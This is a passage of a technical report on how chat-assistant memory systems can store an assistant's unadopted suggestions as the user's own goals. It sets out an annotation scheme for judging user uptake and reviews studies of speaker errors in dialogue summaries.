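# Speaker misattribution in dialogue summaries: when an assistant's suggestions are recorded as the user's own views

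## How chat assistants turn conversations into records about the user

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information about a person from one conversation into the next, a feature their makers call memory. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post about a redesign of the feature. A language model condenses past conversations into short statements about the user, and the assistant receives some of those statements along with a later question. One error this can introduce is speaker misattribution, where the memory presents a goal, preference or belief as the user's own even though the assistant proposed it and the user never adopted it.

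The rest of this report uses the following example, called the teacher transcript. A user writes that they are tired of their job, and the assistant suggests training as a teacher. The user replies, "Interesting, how long does that take?" Afterwards, the assistant's memory contains the line "User wants to become a teacher."

That line is a record, which is one stored statement about a user. The extractor is the model or step that read the conversation and wrote the record. Training as a teacher was a suggestion, meaning an idea, goal, preference or interpretation that the assistant puts forward first. Uptake is what the user does with a suggestion, from ignoring it to adopting it. Here the user asked how long the training would take, a question people ask out of interest or politeness. Neither of the user's messages states a wish to teach, so the record is a misattribution. It presents something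 the assistant said, and the user did not adopt, as the user's own.

### From the conversation to a later prompt

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their memory features mainly for users and leave out most of the engineering. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for AI agents much more fully, so it is a good example, though the commercial products may differ from it in any respect.

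Extraction comes first. Mem0 starts work when a new pair of messages arrives, typically a user message and the assistant's response. The extractor, a language model, gets the prompt

$$P = (S, \{m_{t-m}, \dots, m_{t-2}\}, m_{t-1}, m_t)$$

where $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$ are the new pair, the messages in braces are recent ones that supply context (Chhikara and colleagues set $m$ to 10), and $S$ is a running summary of the whole conversation that a separate module refreshes from time to time. The output is a set of candidate facts.

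In the teacher transcript, the first pair of this kind contains the user's complaint and the assistant's suggestion, but the user's reaction comes in the next pair. An extractor that writes "User wants to become a teacher" after the first pair does so before the user has responded to the suggestion. If it waits for the second pair, it gets "Interesting, how long does that take?", which doesn't mention teaching. To write a statement that will still make sense in three months, the extractor has to take the word "teacher" from the assistant's turn. In doing so, it can lose track of who said what and record a question as a wish. The running summary $S$ can also hide who raised the subject, for example by reducing the exchange to "discussed a move into teaching".

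The storage format determines what is kept besides the sentence itself. Mem0 uses a database with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A graph version stores people, places and concepts as nodes, each with a type, an embedding and metadata such as a creation time, and connects them with labelled relations like "prefers" or "lives_in". The teacher record would become something like (User, wants_to_become, Teacher). A record's provenance is the stored information about who said the content, when, and in which words. Chhikara and colleagues describe no field for the speaker, and the creation time shows at most when the content was said.

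Systems can keep more information about where a record came from. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a research tool that extracts observations from people's exported ChatGPT histories. It takes them only from messages the user wrote and links each one to its source message.

In the next step, updating or merging, Mem0 fetches the stored memories most similar to each candidate fact, ten in the published experiments. A language model then picks one of four operations based on how the texts relate in meaning. ADD creates a new memory, UPDATE enriches an existing one, DELETE removes one that the new information contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing. If the memory already holds "User enjoys coaching their daughter's football team", which the user did say, an UPDATE could produce "User enjoys coaching and wants to become a teacher", mixing the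 user's statement and the assistant's idea in one sentence. DELETE could do more harm, because if the user once said they meant to stay in accounting, the model may treat the teacher record as newer, contradictory information and delete the true one.

ChatGPT's redesigned memory also rewrites its contents as time passes, even if the user says nothing new. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This is sensible for travel plans if the trip took place, but if the memory contains a goal the user never had, the same process could move the wording further from anything the user or the assistant typed.

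Retrieval then selects the material that bears on a new question. A similarity search ranks records by closeness of meaning, so a question about evening courses might bring up the teacher record no matter who first thought of teaching. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to help, rather than searching the history for every response. Gemini determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could be useful for an answer, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. Both descriptions give relevance as the criterion, which does not indicate who said something.

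In the last step, the system inserts the records into the prompt for the new answer. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on personalisation in Gemini, describes a technique named "context packing". A user's emails and photos alone often exceed the million tokens (words or parts of words) that Gemini 3 can take in at once, so the system selects the pieces that seem appropriate and synthesises them, which adds another rewording. Even a record that gets through unchanged reaches the model as a bare assertion, in the same form as "User is vegetarian". If the user then asks for ideas for a free week and the assistant proposes a visit to a local school, it is treating its own earlier suggestion as the user's goal.

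### Single facts, profiles and searches

Some assistants save facts as separate records. Sometimes the user dictates them, as in "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's older help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Such a record leaves little doubt about who was speaking. The risk of misattribution comes from records that the system writes without being asked, which include most of the ChatGPT memories that researchers have examined.

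A rolling profile is a continuous text about the user that the system revises as conversations accumulate. One sentence in it may draw on five chats, which makes it harder to tell who said something than with a single fact, because there may be no single message to check.

An assistant can search old transcripts without keeping a separate record about the user. When a question calls for passages from earlier conversations, the system finds them and adds them to the prompt. Transcripts show who wrote what, so this design can preserve attribution best, but errors are still possible. The search may return only the fragment in which the assistant recommends teacher training, or the model may misread the exchange while composing its answer. The assistant then mentions "your plan to teach" even though the system never stored such a plan.

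All three products combine these designs in late 2026.

| Product | Single facts | Rolling profile or summary | Use of old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, now the legacy option | Improved Memory, a continually updated summary | "Reference chat history" draws on past conversations |
| Claude | Topics, which Claude saves during the chat as short files | Project summaries; a daily synthesis in the legacy Enterprise version | Search on paid plans |
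| Gemini | Instructions that the user gives ("Saved info" in some regions) | Memory, which generates insights from past chats | Gemini can consult past chats for an answer |

The products don't fit these columns neatly. OpenAI distinguishes chats from "information remembered from past chats", which it schedules for deletion when a user turns off "Reference chat history". That setting apparently uses derived notes as well as old transcripts, so an auditor cannot treat it as plain search.

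In August 2026, Claude switched from summarising conversations after they ended to adding topics during them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. A topic can hold more than one fact, so it falls between a list entry and a profile. The new timing matters for the teacher transcript because a system that saves during a conversation may record a suggestion before the user rejects it. Claude's search is a separate function. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches passages and adds them to the prompt, and each search appears in the chat as a tool call, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

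Gemini builds a profile of the user from past chats. In November 2026 it began to show users a version of this profile, called the Memory summary, as a bulleted list in categories such as career and interests (Engadget, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad (*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026).

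A record can also remain after the user deletes the conversation needed to check it. This happens with ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's topics, although Claude's legacy synthesis dropped deleted conversations. Imports make records even harder to check. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes how a user can ask another assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, which saves the details. If that summary contains the misattribution "User wants to become a teacher", it enters Gemini as text the user supplied, while the conversation that would expose the error may remain in another company's product.

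### Whose turns the extractor reads

Mem0 reads both the user's and the assistant's messages. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't say in their help pages and notices whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do too.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe memory as drawing on chats, but their wording only hints at whether that includes the assistant's replies. OpenAI names "past chats" as a source, which would normally include the replies. Yet it tells people who want to remove a saved memory to delete the chat "where you first shared it", as if the content always came from the user. Anthropic writes that Claude generates memory "based on your chats" and gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved. One of its sample search requests begins "What did we discuss", which makes little sense if search covers only one party. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026)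 and the accompanying answers that Memory works by "referencing your chats". It also lists chat summaries and personalised insights among the content that Gemini generates, separately from what users say to it. This correctly identifies Gemini as the author of these records, but doesn't specify which turns the insights come from.

When auditing a chat assistant, it is safer to assume that the extractor sees the assistant's turns. Users often say things like "yes, the second one", and an extractor with only the user's turns would miss much of what they decide because the options appear in the assistant's turns.

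### Errors that look similar

A record can be wrong about the user in ways other than misattribution. Venkatachary lists eight known problems with Gemini's personalisation, including mixed-up timelines, missed life changes and purchases that the user later returned. The list does not include assistant suggestions recorded as the user's views. OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. None of these criteria directly measures whether statements are attributed to the right speaker. A team that uses either scheme for an audit could therefore miss misattribution entirely or classify it as another kind of error.

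The teacher record was wrong from the first day, whereas an outdated record was true when the system stored it. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes someone who tells a chatbot about marathon training, later tears a knee ligament but never mentions it, and keeps getting meal plans for a runner. The marathon record came from the user and became wrong only after the injury.

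A system can mistake a fact about another person for a fact about the user. For example, a parent asks about ADHD symptoms in their child, and weeks later the chatbot tailors its productivity advice to attention difficulties it attributes to the parent. Venkatachary's example is a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother. Google describes this error as mistaking another person's preferences for the user's own, which is easy to confuse with speaker misattribution. In both examples, though, the information came from the user's side and not from an assistant's suggestion.

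Inferences from the user's own words are the hardest records to distinguish from misattributed suggestions. Monteiro and colleagues separate memory, a fact extracted from what the user typed, from inference, a conclusion the user never stated. In their example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and a model can plausibly infer something about her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health, though she mentioned none of them. Such inferences may be correct or badly mistaken, but they all start from Alice's request. In the teacher transcript, "User may be looking for a different job" is an inference of this type because it follows from the user's complaint alone, while "User wants to become a teacher" is not, because the assistant introduced teaching. Monteiro and colleagues' scheme has no category for the second record, since both of its stages begin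 with user input.

### Terms for measurement

Two rates describe how often a memory makes this error, and they have different denominators:

$$\text{per-suggestion rate} = \frac{\text{unadopted suggestions stored as the user's views}}{\text{all unadopted suggestions}}$$

$$\text{per-record rate} = \frac{\text{misattributed records}}{\text{all stored records}}$$

In a hypothetical log with 200 unadopted suggestions and 1,000 records, if 20 of the suggestions are each recorded once as the user's view, the per-suggestion rate is 10% and the per-record rate is 2%. An assistant that makes many suggestions to a user who volunteers few facts can have a high per-record rate even if its extractor rarely misattributes a suggestion. Duplicates can also raise the per-record rate alone. If each of those 20 suggestions produced two records and the total stayed at 1,000, the per-record rate would double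 to 4% and the per-suggestion rate would stay at 10%.

A self-report is what a person says about their own goals, preferences, beliefs or feelings. Examples are a user saying "I'm tired of my job" and the same user telling a friend, when asked six months later, what they want to do next.

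## How to decide whose idea a record contains

To calculate either rate, someone has to read transcripts and decide which suggestions the user adopted. Two annotators who go by feel will often disagree about a reply like "Interesting, how long does that take?" They have a better chance of agreeing if they answer three questions in a fixed order:

1. Who introduced the idea?
2. What did the user do with it?
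3. Does the record's wording go further than the user did?

Annotators should answer the first two from the transcript alone, before they see the record. Someone who has already read "User wants to become a teacher" is more likely to find that wish in the conversation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured a similar effect among people labelling quotations. When they saw a language model's suggested labels, the overlap between their choices and the model's rose by 40% or more at the usual cut-off of three annotators. To avoid this, a colleague or a script can give annotators the idea as a bare noun phrase, here "training as a teacher", so that no verb hints at how the user felt about it.

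### Who introduced the idea

The annotator copies out the earliest turn that contains the idea, in this conversation or a previous one, and labels the record *user*, *assistant*, *shared* or *unclear*. A turn only counts if it states the idea in as much detail as the noun phrase does. "I'm tired of my job" is about work but doesn't mention teaching, so the teacher transcript gets *assistant*. *Unclear* is for records whose source conversation is missing, such as those a user imported from another product.

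The *shared* label exists because people often develop ideas together. In *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, the psychologist Clark describes two people, Ann and Burton, assembling a TV stand. Burton asks whether a peg is big enough, Ann guesses that it is because it has no other side to come out of, and Burton agrees. According to Clark, their conclusion belongs to neither of them alone. The same thing happens in a chat if the assistant suggests school teaching and the user answers, "Not in a school, but I could see myself training adults." The annotator then has two ideas to label. School teaching came from the assistant and the user rejected it, while training adults is shared.

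### What the user did with it

For the second question, the annotator takes the user's latest position on the idea, goes down this list and stops at the first yes:

1. Did the user turn the idea down? Label it *rejected*.
2. Did the user state it as their own goal, preference or belief, beyond the task in hand? Label it *adopted as a lasting goal*.
3. Did the user tell the assistant to go ahead with it, or make use of it, for the task in hand? Label it *accepted for this task*.
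4. Did the user ask about it or weigh it up? Label it *explored*.
5. Did the user show only that they had read it? Label it *acknowledged*.
6. If none of these applies, label it *ignored*.

If two labels seem defensible, the annotator picks the one that commits the user to less. For example, "I don't know, I'm not great with kids" counts as *explored* because it only raises a doubt, though it could pass for a refusal. This rule will sometimes understate what a user meant. That is a less serious mistake than overstating it, because the assistant can still ask the user, which it would have no reason to do if the record were too strong.

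The list relies on what the user said and did, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin. In Hamblin's model of dialogue, each participant has a commitment store, a set of statements that grows and shrinks during the conversation. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Editors’ Introduction*, define a commitment as a proposition that someone has "gone on record as accepting", and contrast it with beliefs and desires, which are private. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, also infers a person's commitments from their words and actions. The phrase "wants to" in the teacher record describes a desire, so a transcript can settle whether the user went on record as wanting to teach, but not whether they actually want to.

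Accepting an idea for a task is narrower in scope than adopting it. When Burton says "Now let's do this one" and Ann replies "Okay", she agrees to the next step in building a TV stand. Clark uses another term, public self-commitment, for telling someone about your own plan, such as going for coffee at noon. A user who writes "I'm applying for the September course" is doing something similar. They can still change their mind, but the plan is theirs and will outlast the chat.

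### Understanding a suggestion without accepting it

The labels *acknowledged* and *explored* are for replies that show only that the user understood the suggestion. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, describe how two speakers establish this understanding. One speaker presents an utterance, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe that the understanding is good enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this second phase "acceptance", but they mean accepting that the utterance has been understood, which is compatible with disagreeing with all of it. For example, a user who replies "No, I'd hate that" rejects the suggestion but shows that they understood it.

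They list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continued attention
- starting on a relevant next contribution
- an acknowledgement such as "uh huh"
- a demonstration, for example a paraphrase
- a display, which repeats the speaker's words verbatim

The reply "Interesting, how long does that take?" combines an acknowledgement with a relevant next contribution. "So I'd be back at university for a year?" would be a demonstration, and "Teacher training, hm" would be a display. None of these replies commits the user to anything. In one of Clark and Schaefer's examples, a speaker gives a book's reference number, "F six two", and the partner repeats it to show that they heard it correctly.

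The stronger the evidence that a user has understood the assistant, the more of the assistant's wording appears in the user's turn. A memory system's extractor that reads only the user's messages, or a checker that searches them for the word "teacher", would find the word in "Teacher training, hm" and might treat it as the user's own statement.

Stevanovic (2012), in *Establishing joint decisions in a dyad*, studied video recordings of workplace planning meetings and found that a proposal needs access (roughly, a grasp of what the proposal is about), agreement and commitment to become a joint decision. Without all three, it can end as a non-decision or a unilateral decision. The user in the teacher transcript has shown access but has not agreed or committed to anything. Storing a plan to teach in the memory would turn this non-decision into a unilateral decision.

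### How far to read

An annotator who stops at the suggestion, or at the first reply, will get many labels wrong. Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Finding Common Ground*, when they annotated phone conversations between friends and relatives. For each statement, they marked whether each speaker certainly believed it, possibly believed it, certainly disbelieved it or expressed no belief. They then marked, separately for each speaker, whether it had just entered the speakers' common ground, was already there or had been rejected, since two people can leave a conversation with different ideas of what they agreed on. For example, when one speaker asks, "So you've been leading the life of Reilly huh?", an annotator can't tell what the other believes until they answer, "No. Not really."

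Markowska and colleagues' four annotators reached substantial agreement, which is encouraging for this sort of labelling. But the study covered only beliefs and left desires and goals to later work, so a team that labels goals has to measure agreement among its own annotators.

Positions also change over several turns. Di Eugenio, Jordan and colleagues (2000), in *The agreement process*, had pairs of people exchange typed messages to furnish two rooms, each person with a private budget and furniture list. In one dialogue the pair had apparently settled on green chairs when one partner wrote "change the chairs" and offered red ones. The researchers found it more useful to track who was committed to what than to label single replies as acceptances or rejections, partly because this let them recognise passive acceptance.

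In an audit, the annotator needs to note the turn at which each uptake label begins to apply. They can then compare a record with what the user had said, if anything, when the system wrote it.

Di Eugenio and colleagues also separate proposals, which a speaker is ready to commit to, from "partner decidable options", which the speaker knows too little to commit to and leaves to the partner to decide. Most of an assistant's suggestions about a user's life are of the second type, because the assistant doesn't know things like whether the user can afford a year without a salary.

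### Comparing the record with the uptake

The annotator now looks at the record for the first time. The table gives six replies to the suggestion in the teacher transcript, each with an accurate record and an overstated one.

| Uptake | User's reply | Accurate record | Overstated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | "Anyway, can you fix this spreadsheet formula?" | User is tired of their job. | User is open to a career in teaching. |
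| Acknowledged | "Ha, okay." | The assistant suggested teacher training; the user gave no opinion. | User is interested in teaching. |
| Explored | "Interesting, how long does that take?" | After the assistant suggested teacher training, the user asked how long it takes. | User wants to become a teacher. |
| Accepted for this task | "Sure, add it to the list of careers you're making for me." | User had the assistant include teaching in a list of possible careers. | User plans to retrain as a teacher. |
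| Adopted as a lasting goal | "I'm going to do it. I'm applying for the September course." | User has decided to apply for teacher training in September, an idea the assistant suggested. | User has always wanted to teach. |
| Rejected | "No, I'd hate standing in front of a class." | User does not want to teach and would hate standing in front of a class. | User is considering teaching but has some doubts. |

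When the user ignores the suggestion, the best record leaves teaching out. The system can also keep the suggestion as an event. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, separates concrete events in the interaction from the user's profile and from facts the user provided. "The assistant suggested teacher training" would fit among the events without implying anything about the user's wishes.

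Annotators will probably disagree most about mild phrases such as "interested in", "open to" and "considering", so it helps to agree beforehand on what common wordings mean. "Wants", "plans", "prefers" and "believes" fit only if the user adopted the idea. "Chose" or "used", with the task named, fits if the user accepted the idea for that task, and "asked about" fits if the user explored it. "Is considering" is reasonable after "I'm wondering if I could afford that", but a question about the length of a course supports only "asked about".

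For the per-suggestion rate, every label except *adopted as a lasting goal* counts as unadopted, including *accepted for this task*.

### Hard cases

"Sounds good" can mean "I'll do that", "please continue" or "thanks, I'm done". *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) distinguishes assertions from mere concessions. Speakers have to defend what they assert if someone asks, but when they merely concede a statement, they only let the other side use it. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter asks whether Olga would agree that the almanac is right, she says yes, and he then asks why she thinks so. His question is misplaced, since she only went along with something he had put forward.

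Krabbe writes about arguments over facts, but the same test works for goals. Suppose the assistant asks, "Why do you want to be a teacher?" The test is whether the user owes it an answer or could fairly reply, "I don't, you brought it up." A user who has only said "sounds good" could fairly give that reply. The label is then *accepted for this task* if the assistant had offered to do something, such as compare courses, and *acknowledged* if it had not. Some concessions, which Krabbe calls free, can also be withdrawn without giving a reason, and a user who said "sounds good" should be able to drop the subject just as easily.

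Some formal models of dialogue treat silence as consent. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) sets out a system in which a statement normally goes into the commitment stores of both participants, and a listener who disagrees has to deny or withdraw it. By that rule, a user who says nothing has agreed with the assistant. But even then, the user has agreed only to the statement "You could train as a teacher", which doesn't mean that they want to.

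*Joint Practical Deliberation* (De Kenessey, 2017) contrasts two ways of deciding together. Under propose-and-ratify, a proposal takes effect only if the other person explicitly accepts it. Under propose-and-challenge, it takes effect unless someone objects. Propose-and-challenge gives the proposer disproportionate power, which can be worthwhile when several people are unloading a removal van and put one of them in charge. Few users would knowingly give an assistant that power over their choice of career. A user who changes the subject or closes the window has therefore *ignored* the suggestion. They may have privately decided to become a teacher, but the system has no evidence of it.

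A user can also skip the "yes" and simply act on the suggestion. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* found that people who solve problems together often don't say whether they accept a contribution, so the speaker has to infer acceptance from what the other person says next. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found a similar pattern in 395 proposals by assistants in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users accepted 41.3% of the proposals implicitly, by carrying on with the proposed activity, and only 7.3% explicitly. They didn't take up another 24.3%. The study covered only proposals about how the assistant would proceed, not advice for the user to act on, so the percentages can't be applied to career suggestions, but they do suggest that annotators will seldom find a clear "yes". If the user's next message is "Draft my application for the course",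 the label is *accepted for this task*, and the record should mention the draft application. The request is strong evidence of a plan, but people also write applications to see how they feel about them.

Suppose a user writes "Give me five career goals", the assistant's third goal is "Qualify as a teacher by 2029", and the user answers "Great, thanks." The request came from the user and the goal from the assistant, so the goal's origin is *assistant* and its uptake is *accepted for this task*. The user may only need five goals for an appraisal form. An accurate record would be "User asked the assistant to draft five career goals", while "User's goal is to qualify as a teacher by 2029" would overstate the user's commitment. If the user edits the list, each goal needs its own label. A goal that they rewrite as "Teach maths to adults" becomes shared, and if they add "these are exactly what I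 want", they have adopted all five.

Weeks later, the same user might write, "Since I'm going to be a teacher, should I keep paying into this pension?" From that message on, the label is *adopted as a lasting goal*, but the origin remains *assistant*. If a record from the first conversation already listed this goal as the user's, it was still wrong when the system wrote it. The annotator also has to check what came just before the new message. If the assistant had opened with "How is your plan to teach going?", a reply like "Oh, the teaching thing, remind me how long it takes?" only echoes the assistant's words and counts as *explored*. "You told me to become a teacher" reports what the assistant said without adopting the goal.

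In the last case, the user hints at an idea before the assistant states it. The user writes, "The best part of my week is showing new people how things work," and the assistant replies that they might enjoy teaching. The assistant may have put into words something the user already felt. Walton regards this as one of the benefits of a good discussion and calls it the maieutic function, after the Greek for midwifery. Walton and Krabbe recognise "dark-side" commitments as well as those people state openly. Others can only infer these dark-side commitments, and the person may not know about them. The other party may have a fairly good idea of such a commitment and can test it by asking, "Are you committed to this or not?"

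The origin in this case is *shared*, and the annotator should separate the interpretation from the goal. If the user answers "Yes, that's exactly it", they have adopted the interpretation, so "User enjoys teaching people" is accurate, but "User wants to become a teacher" still overstates what they said. If the user doesn't answer, the accurate record is "User enjoys showing new colleagues how things work", which is closest to their own words.

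### If the user takes the advice

People often adopt ideas from advisers. Someone who takes up swimming on a doctor's advice and keeps it up for ten years likes swimming as much as anyone else does. In Krabbe's account, a critical discussion succeeds when one side changes its position. For example, Olga doubts that the skating weather will last, Peter cites the almanac, and she answers, "OK. We may count on it." It would be odd to say that the belief is still only Peter's. Likewise, a record that attributes an idea to the user is not wrong merely because the assistant had the idea first, and a memory that discarded every idea the assistant suggested would lose decisions the user really made.

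The objection is right about origin, and it is the reason for giving origin and adoption separate labels. A record can be wrong about either one or about both:

| | Adoption correct | Adoption overstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin correct or not stated** | "User has decided to train as a teacher", after the user said so | "User wants to become a teacher", after the user asked how long it takes |
| **Origin wrong** | "User came up with the idea of teaching and has decided to train", after the user took the assistant's advice | "User came up with the idea of teaching and wants to do it", after the user asked how long it takes |

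Only the records in the right-hand column are misattributions that count towards the two rates. The one at the bottom left describes a real goal but is wrong about where it came from, so an audit should count it separately. Where a goal came from can matter later. If the user took up teaching because the assistant told them that the training lasts one year, and it turns out to last three, an accurate record would help a reader trace the mistake to the assistant, but a record that the user thought of teaching alone would not.

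## What studies of dialogue summaries found about speaker errors

Researchers began labelling errors in automatic summaries of conversations several years before ChatGPT had memory, and some studies counted statements or actions credited to the wrong person. Most of this work covers chats between friends, meetings and medical visits. Nobody in this field tried to count suggestions that an assistant made and a user never adopted, so the published figures don't show how often such suggestions are misattributed, either per suggestion or per record. They do give an idea of how often summaries get the speaker wrong.

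### Why summaries mix up speakers

A transcript labels each turn with its speaker, and people refer to themselves and each other as "I" and "you". A summary usually drops the labels and describes everyone in the third person. The summarizer therefore has to replace each "I" and "you" with a name or role, and the right replacement depends on who is speaking.

If the assistant in the teacher transcript wrote, "You could train as a teacher," the grammatical subject would be the user, even though the assistant is speaking. A full third-person version mentions both: "The assistant suggested that the user could train as a teacher." Shortening this will probably produce "The user could train as a teacher", because the original names the assistant only in the speaker label. Replacing "could" with "wants to" then turns the assistant's suggestion into the user's own wish.

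People also spread a single point over several turns. In *Capturing Speaker Incorrectness*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) give an example where Molly offers her friends a free concert ticket. Hannah declines because she doesn't like the band, and Anna accepts enthusiastically. According to the automatic summary, neither Hannah nor Anna likes the band. Anna's reply doesn't mention the band or the concert, so it makes sense only together with Molly's offer. The summarizer apparently merged it with Hannah's answer.

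Chen and Yang (2020) examined 100 chats for their paper *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization*. In 33% of the chats, references to other people and things made summarising harder. In 30%, a speaker changed roles, such as from asking questions to answering them. *CADS* (2024), a review of research on dialogue summaries, lists speakers as one of six main areas of difficulty.

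### Chats between friends, 2020 to 2024

Chen and Yang trained a summarizer based on BART, a language model from 2019, and compared its summaries of 100 chats with human-written ones. The chats came from SAMSum, a collection of about 16,000 messenger-style conversations that linguists wrote and summarised. On average, a chat has 11 turns and its summary has about 23 words. Chen and Yang found "wrong references" in 27% of the model's summaries, meaning the summary linked someone's actions or whereabouts to the wrong speaker. Only missing information was more common, at 37%. Wrong references cover actions as well as statements, so the share of summaries with a misattributed statement may be lower.

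Lee and colleagues used the same 100 chats to check a smaller, standard version of BART. They judged 47% of its summaries correct. Nearly half of the rest, or about a quarter of all summaries, had speaker-related errors. This is close to Chen and Yang's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two studies had used different chats.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization*, had five summaries of each of 150 SAMSum chats checked for factual errors. A human wrote one summary of each chat, and four BART-based systems wrote the others. Two annotators labelled each summary, and a third decided when they disagreed about whether it contained an error. Between 36% and 50% of each system's summaries had at least one factual error, compared with about 17% of the human ones.

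Wang and colleagues separate subject and object errors, where the summary gets wrong who did something or whom it was done to, from pronoun errors. In one chat, Fiona doesn't know what to arrange for her father's birthday. Jonathan suggests paintball, and she likes the idea. The human summary correctly attributes the suggestion to Jonathan. "Jonathan doesn't know what to give his father" would be a subject error. Subject and object errors were one of the two most frequent types, along with wrong details such as dates and places, but Wang and colleagues give no percentage for either in the text. One of the four systems had an added component for working out who each pronoun refers to, and it made more errors overall than plain BART.

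They also tested whether summarizers prefer the right speaker. They took a correct summary, swapped the speakers' names, and calculated how probable a model found each version, given the chat:

$$GS(S \mid D) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, D)$$

Here $D$ is the dialogue, $S$ is a summary with tokens $y_1$ to $y_L$, and the score is the average log probability per token. The model passes a comparison if it gives the correct summary the higher score. The swapped version is just as fluent and contains almost the same words, so the model has to use the dialogue to tell the two apart. The large version of BART passed 84% of these comparisons and T5-small, the smallest model tested, passed 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

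Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, did similar work with newer models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B. They used dialogues from SAMSum and from DialogSum, which is a collection of spoken dialogues. Two professional fact-checkers marked the passages in each summary that the dialogue didn't support, and a linguist on the team sorted them by type. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one unsupported passage. This was better than the older systems, but earlier research had found a rate below 5% for GPT-3's summaries of news articles.

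Their "referential errors" include both pronouns or nouns that refer to the wrong thing and misattributions, which credit information or a statement to the wrong source. Misattributions made up only 5% of referential errors in BART's summaries, but 58% in those of GPT-4 and Alpaca. Referential errors as a whole were about equally common in both groups, so the newer models still had trouble keeping track of people, and more of their mistakes were about who said something. In one example, a speaker asks the other to call or email them, and the summary credits the request to the person who received it.

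Ferracane and colleagues don't state in their text what share of all errors were misattributions, but other figures set an upper limit. About 38% of the newer models' errors were "circumstantial inferences", plausible conclusions that nobody had stated, and 17% were logical errors. That leaves at most about 45% for referential errors and the rarer types. If 58% of referential errors were misattributions, then misattributions made up at most about 26% of all errors.

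The large share of circumstantial inferences also matters for memory. One summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter, apparently because Cameron calls Peyton "Honey". Ferracane and colleagues consider some of these inferences reasonable in everyday conversation. An annotator using their scheme might label "User wants to become a teacher" a circumstantial inference, since asking how long the training takes is weak evidence of wanting to teach. A count of speaker errors would then not include it.

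### Conversations between a person and an assistant

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) examines the setting closest to a chat assistant's memory. The researchers chose 200 conversations of at least four turns from a public Anthropic dataset of people talking to an AI assistant. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarised each one in a paragraph. Two in-house annotators checked every summary for ten types of error, marked the relevant sentences and gave their reasons. The researchers settled disagreements and discarded eight poor items, leaving 192 conversations.

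Five of the error types concern turns and speakers:

- *wrong turn sequence*: the summary puts turns in the wrong order
- *missed turn*: the summary leaves out a turn
- *speaker misattribution*: the summary swaps the speakers or refers to the wrong one
- *speaker identity bias*: the summary assumes something like the user's gender
- *viewpoint distortion*: the summary presents something a speaker said as a fact

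The other five concern what was said within a turn: linking the wrong items together, changing the meaning, adding things nobody said, adding outside explanations, and leaving out details.

About 70% of the summaries contained at least one hallucination, not counting omissions and viewpoint distortion. Hallucinations at the level of turns and speakers appeared in 24% of summaries. This category covers wrong turn sequence, speaker misattribution and speaker identity bias, but speaker identity bias never occurred. Ramnath and colleagues plot speaker misattribution separately in a chart but don't state its rate in the text. The rate is at most 24%, and it is lower if any summary had a wrong turn sequence but no other error in this category.

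The 192 summaries contain 835 sentences, and summaries with speaker misattribution had one affected sentence on average. If all 24% of summaries had this error, it would affect about 46 sentences, which gives a rough upper limit of 5.5% of sentences. A per-sentence limit is more useful for comparison with a memory made of single records. It isn't a per-record rate, though, because many of the summary sentences describe what the assistant did, which a memory would not normally store.

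In their example of speaker misattribution, the assistant finds a recipe, the user writes that it sounds "very yummy", and the summary attributes this opinion to the assistant. This is the reverse of the error in the teacher record. The definition covers both kinds of error, and the published rates do not separate them.

The instructions given to Llama may also have made its task easier than memory extraction. The prompt asked for active-voice sentences about the user and the assistant, so Llama could report a suggestion in a sentence with the assistant as the subject. An extractor that writes only about the user has to leave the suggestion out or phrase it as something about the user.

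### The same error under other names

DIAL-SUMMER's scheme does not always count it as speaker misattribution when a summary records an assistant's suggestion as the user's view, because the category depends on the summary's wording. The table applies the published definitions to five possible sentences about the teacher transcript.

| Sentence in the summary | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
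| "The user suggested training as a teacher." | Speaker misattribution | The assistant made the suggestion. |
| "The user asked about becoming a teacher, and the assistant recommended it." | Wrong turn sequence | The recommendation came before the question. |
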